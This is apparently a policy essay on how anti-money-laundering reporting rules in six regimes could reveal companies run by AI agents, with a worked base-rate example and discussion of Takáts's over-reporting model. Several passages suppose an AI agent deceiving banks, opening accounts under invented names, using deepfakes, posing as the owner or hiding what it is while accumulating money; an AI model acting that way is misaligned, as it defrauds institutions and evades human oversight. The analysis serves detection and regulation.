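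Regulators have so far written about AI mainly as a tool for criminals or for banks. Patomak's *Combatting AI-Enabled Fraud* lists a FATF paper of December 2025 on AI and deepfakes and a FinCEN alert of November 2024 on forged identity documents. The AI chapter of the U.S. Department of the Treasury's report to Congress, *Innovative Technologies to Counter Illicit Finance Involving Digital Assets* (2026), discusses how banks use AI to detect laundering and how criminals use AI-generated identities to open accounts, and it promises guidance to encourage banks to use AI. The report's chapter on digital identity does at least recognise that devices, wallets and organisations can have verifiable identities of their own.

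No regulator in the five regimes appears to have published guidance on accounts that an AI agent runs for a lawful customer. KPMG advises assuming that existing rules apply, because they contain no exception for agents. Gorelov proposes that banks adopt a "know your agent" framework, under which they would verify where an agent came from and who owns it, record what the customer allows it to do, and keep monitoring it. He thinks existing American rules might already require banks to link every agent to a verified customer, but no American regulator appears to have adopted that view. The test company would easily pass such a check, but the bank would gain a record, which it lacks today, that an agent was making the decisions.

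### Ten thousand reports, five cases

Suppose legislators did not wait for such a signal and required banks to report fast growth. In an invented example, a country has 2 million business accounts, and 10,000 of them (0.5 per cent) grow at least tenfold in a given year. AI agents run five of the companies that hold these fast-growing accounts. A duty to report tenfold growth would catch all five, along with 9,995 others, so one report in 2,000 would concern an AI-run company.

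FIU-Nederland could manage the extra workload. Ten thousand reports would add about 0.3 per cent to what it received in 2025, and at an hour each they would occupy about six analysts for a year. But an analyst would learn little from each report. It would show that revenue had grown, and growth looks the same whether a person or an agent is behind it. To find the five, the FIU would have to question thousands of companies that had merely been successful.

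The economist Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modelled how too many reports can make each one less useful. In the model, a bank receives an imperfect signal of whether a transaction is money laundering, but it can tell the government only "report" or "no report". The government uses this to decide how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it later proves laundering in a transaction the bank did not report, but it does not fine false alarms. With moderate fines, the bank reports when the signal is bad. If fines are too high, it also reports when the signal is reassuring. In the extreme case, it reports everything, and the government learns no more than if the bank had reported nothing.

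His formula for updating on a signal also fits the invented example. Let *a* be the share of AI-run companies among the fast growers, here 0.0005, and let *d* be the probability that the signal gives the right answer, which the model assumes is the same for both kinds of company. If banks report only the companies that the signal picks out, the share of those reports that concern AI-run companies is:

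*ad* / (*ad* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*))

| Signal of AI control | Expected reports | AI-run companies among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, banks report all fast growers | 10,000 | 5 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Right 90% of the time | about 1,004 | 4.5 | about 1 in 223 |
| Right 99% of the time | about 105 | 4.95 | about 1 in 21 |

An FIU could investigate 105 companies properly, but no bank has a signal known to be that good. The step from 90 to 99 per cent removes nine tenths of the false alarms. Even the better signal would produce about 20,000 reports, nearly all of them wrong, if it were applied to all 2 million accounts instead of the fast growers.

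Takáts's model does not exactly fit a fixed growth rule, because he treats fixed rules as a simpler problem. Such a rule itself produces the excess reports, so lower fines would not reduce them. His mechanism would apply if legislators told banks to use their judgement and report companies they suspected of being run by an AI. A bank that could not tell which companies were, and that was fined only for the cases it missed, would be safest reporting all 10,000.

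Takáts suggests lower fines and a fee for each report, so that a bank bears some of the cost of false alarms. He also argues that the fine for a missed report should fall as the harm from the crime rises, though most legislators would expect the opposite. The government should investigate more harmful crimes harder, which makes it more likely to discover what the bank missed. This already gives the bank a stronger reason to report, and a higher fine would push it to report too much. A parliament frightened by AI would be tempted to threaten banks with very large fines, which in this model would leave officials knowing less. Canada's fortyfold increase in its maximum penalty for failing to report a suspicion goes against this advice, while American policy since 2025 is closer to it.

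The evidence on over-reporting is mixed. Takáts points out that in the years before his paper, American fines and reports both rose while money-laundering prosecutions fell. That fits the model, but prosecutions can fall for other reasons. Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues still treat excessive reporting as a crucial shortcoming that any such system has to address.

Italian data suggest that pressure on banks can work better than the model implies. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used detailed records from the Bank of Italy and the Italian FIU to compare how banks' reporting changed after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially when the authorities intervened afterwards, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. But Italian bank staff were looking for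 money laundering, which training and decades of examples help them recognise. Nobody has comparable experience with companies run by AI agents, so Takáts's warning is probably the better guide to how banks would report them.

### Searching the reports later

In Takáts's model, the government uses each report once, when it decides whether to investigate. Real FIUs keep their reports, so one that seems unimportant now can help answer a later question. According to the Treasury's report to Congress, FinCEN used reports on ransomware to estimate that victims paid $1.1 billion in 2023 and about $734 million in 2024. Analysis of Bank Secrecy Act reports also showed that criminals had opened accounts with identities apparently produced by generative AI and used the accounts to launder the proceeds of fraud.

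The same could happen with the 10,000 reports on fast-growing companies. If an AI developer supplied the five names two years later, the reports might show when each company began to grow and which banks it used, and this possible later use is the best argument for collecting reports that nobody has time to read.

Its weakness is that somebody has to know what to search for. FinCEN could find forged identities because its alert had told banks which signs to look for, and banks had written about them. A report that records only tenfold growth includes nothing about AI, so an analyst without a list of names would face the same 10,000 companies as before. Meanwhile, the agent would have had two more years to accumulate money.

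A large store of reports is also more useful to FINTRAC, which depends on what businesses must send it, than to an FIU that can question any bank without a prior report, as European units will be able to do from July 2027. For those units, the reports mainly save time and show which bank to ask.

### Australia's duty to report a false identity

Under section 41 of Australia's Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act 2006, a bank must report a customer if it suspects on reasonable grounds that the customer, or a representative dealing with the bank for the customer, is not who they claim to be. Most honest companies never trigger this duty, however fast they grow. The bank does not need to suspect a crime, and there is no minimum amount. It has three business days to send the report to AUSTRAC, the Australian FIU.

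Both provisions appear in the text in force on 4 June 2026 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026). The register also lists a newer version of the *Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act 2006*, dated 1 October 2026. The changes that the government put to parliament in March concern other matters, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *2026 Reforms to the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act 2006*. They would change the definition of terrorist financing and let AUSTRAC's chief executive restrict or prohibit high-risk products, services and ways of delivering them. Nothing in that description suggests that the identity trigger has been removed.

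The trigger would cover an AI agent that opened an account under an invented name or used a deepfake to pass a video check. It might also cover an agent that answered the bank's questions while pretending to be the owner. A lawyer could object that software cannot be anybody's legal representative, or that the owner had allowed it to write in his name, as he might allow a secretary to. These objections would rarely matter at the reporting stage, because a bank that noticed the deception would normally suspect a human impostor and have to report that suspicion.

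None of the three versions of the test company would set off the identity trigger if nobody lied about who they were. In the unexplained-control version, the owner admits he does not know who is in charge, but that is not a false claim about his identity. AUSTRAC lists a customer who seems to act for an undisclosed third party as a warning sign, but it cautions that one sign may not be enough. It also gives an unusual transaction reported "just in case" as an example of a badly explained report. An Australian bank would therefore probably report the unexplained-control version for the same reason as banks elsewhere.

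Australia would receive reports on the cross-border version for a different reason. The Act requires a report on international transfers and sets no minimum amount, although the rules made under it can add conditions and exceptions. The Act also requires exchanges to report when they send crypto-assets to a customer's own wallet without having verified who controls it. This closes the gap that the Canadian rules leave for crypto-assets bought from a domestic exchange. But an exchange could avoid the report by verifying that the wallet belonged to the company, even if only the agent held the password.

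Some follow-up powers are also broader. Once a bank has reported, AUSTRAC, the federal police, the tax commissioner and several other officials can demand further information about the matter from the bank "or any other person". They could therefore question the company's cloud provider, which has no reporting duty of its own.

A false identity is a better trigger than growth. It is much rarer among honest companies, so it produces fewer false alarms, and an agent that hides what it is gives more cause for concern than one that says so openly. But banks would see most such cases as ordinary identity fraud, and the report might never mention an AI. A well-behaved agent could also avoid the trigger permanently by telling the truth about what it is.

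### The smallest change in each regime

Guidance could make AI-run companies easier to find among existing reports, but it could not require a bank to report a company whose money and purposes were lawful. In four of the five regimes, such a requirement would take a statute or an EU regulation.

| Regime | What guidance could do | Smallest binding change | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | FinCEN could ask banks to mention AI control in the reports they already file | Statute: a duty for AI-run companies to register, after which FinCEN could require reports on unregistered ones | Congress or a state legislature, then FinCEN |
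| United Kingdom | Industry guidance could name an owner who cannot say who is in charge as a warning sign | Statute: an offence of running an unregistered AI company, which would make its income criminal property | Parliament |
| Netherlands, until July 2027 | Supervisors could give the same warning sign | Decree: a new fixed indicator, for example for large computing bills | The government |
| European Union | AMLA could describe AI-run accounts in its guidelines | EU regulation: an amendment to Article 69 | The European Parliament and the Council, after a proposal from the Commission |
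| Canada | FINTRAC could publish warning signs for AI-run companies | Statute: a separate ground for disclosing reports on dangerous AI systems | Parliament |

The Dutch change would be the quickest and the least durable. Only Canada's would concern disclosure, so it would do nothing about a company whose payments all stayed within Canada.

The American and British changes would work indirectly. Officials would find honest companies in the register, and bank reports would matter only for companies that had not registered. An EU member state could try something similar without waiting for the EU to act, by creating an offence serious enough to count as criminal activity under Article 69.

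The easiest useful step would be for banks to ask business customers whether software makes payments without a person approving each one, and for FIUs to add a field for the answer to their report forms. This would not widen any duty to report. In the United States, the Treasury has delegated the necessary rule-making power to FinCEN's director, and FinCEN's proposal on customer checks is still open. In the EU, AMLA could put the field in the templates it is drafting. An honest answer would give the bank a signal it now lacks, and a lie, if discovered, would give it grounds for suspicion, much as a false identity does in Australia.

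The question would have to exclude accounting programs that follow fixed rules, or nearly every company would answer yes. It would also become less informative as more companies use agents. If AI agents ran 5,000 of the 10,000 fast-growing companies instead of five, knowing that an agent was in control would help an FIU very little in deciding which ones to worry about. A bank would then learn more by asking whether a named person could stop the agent and when that person had last checked what it was doing.
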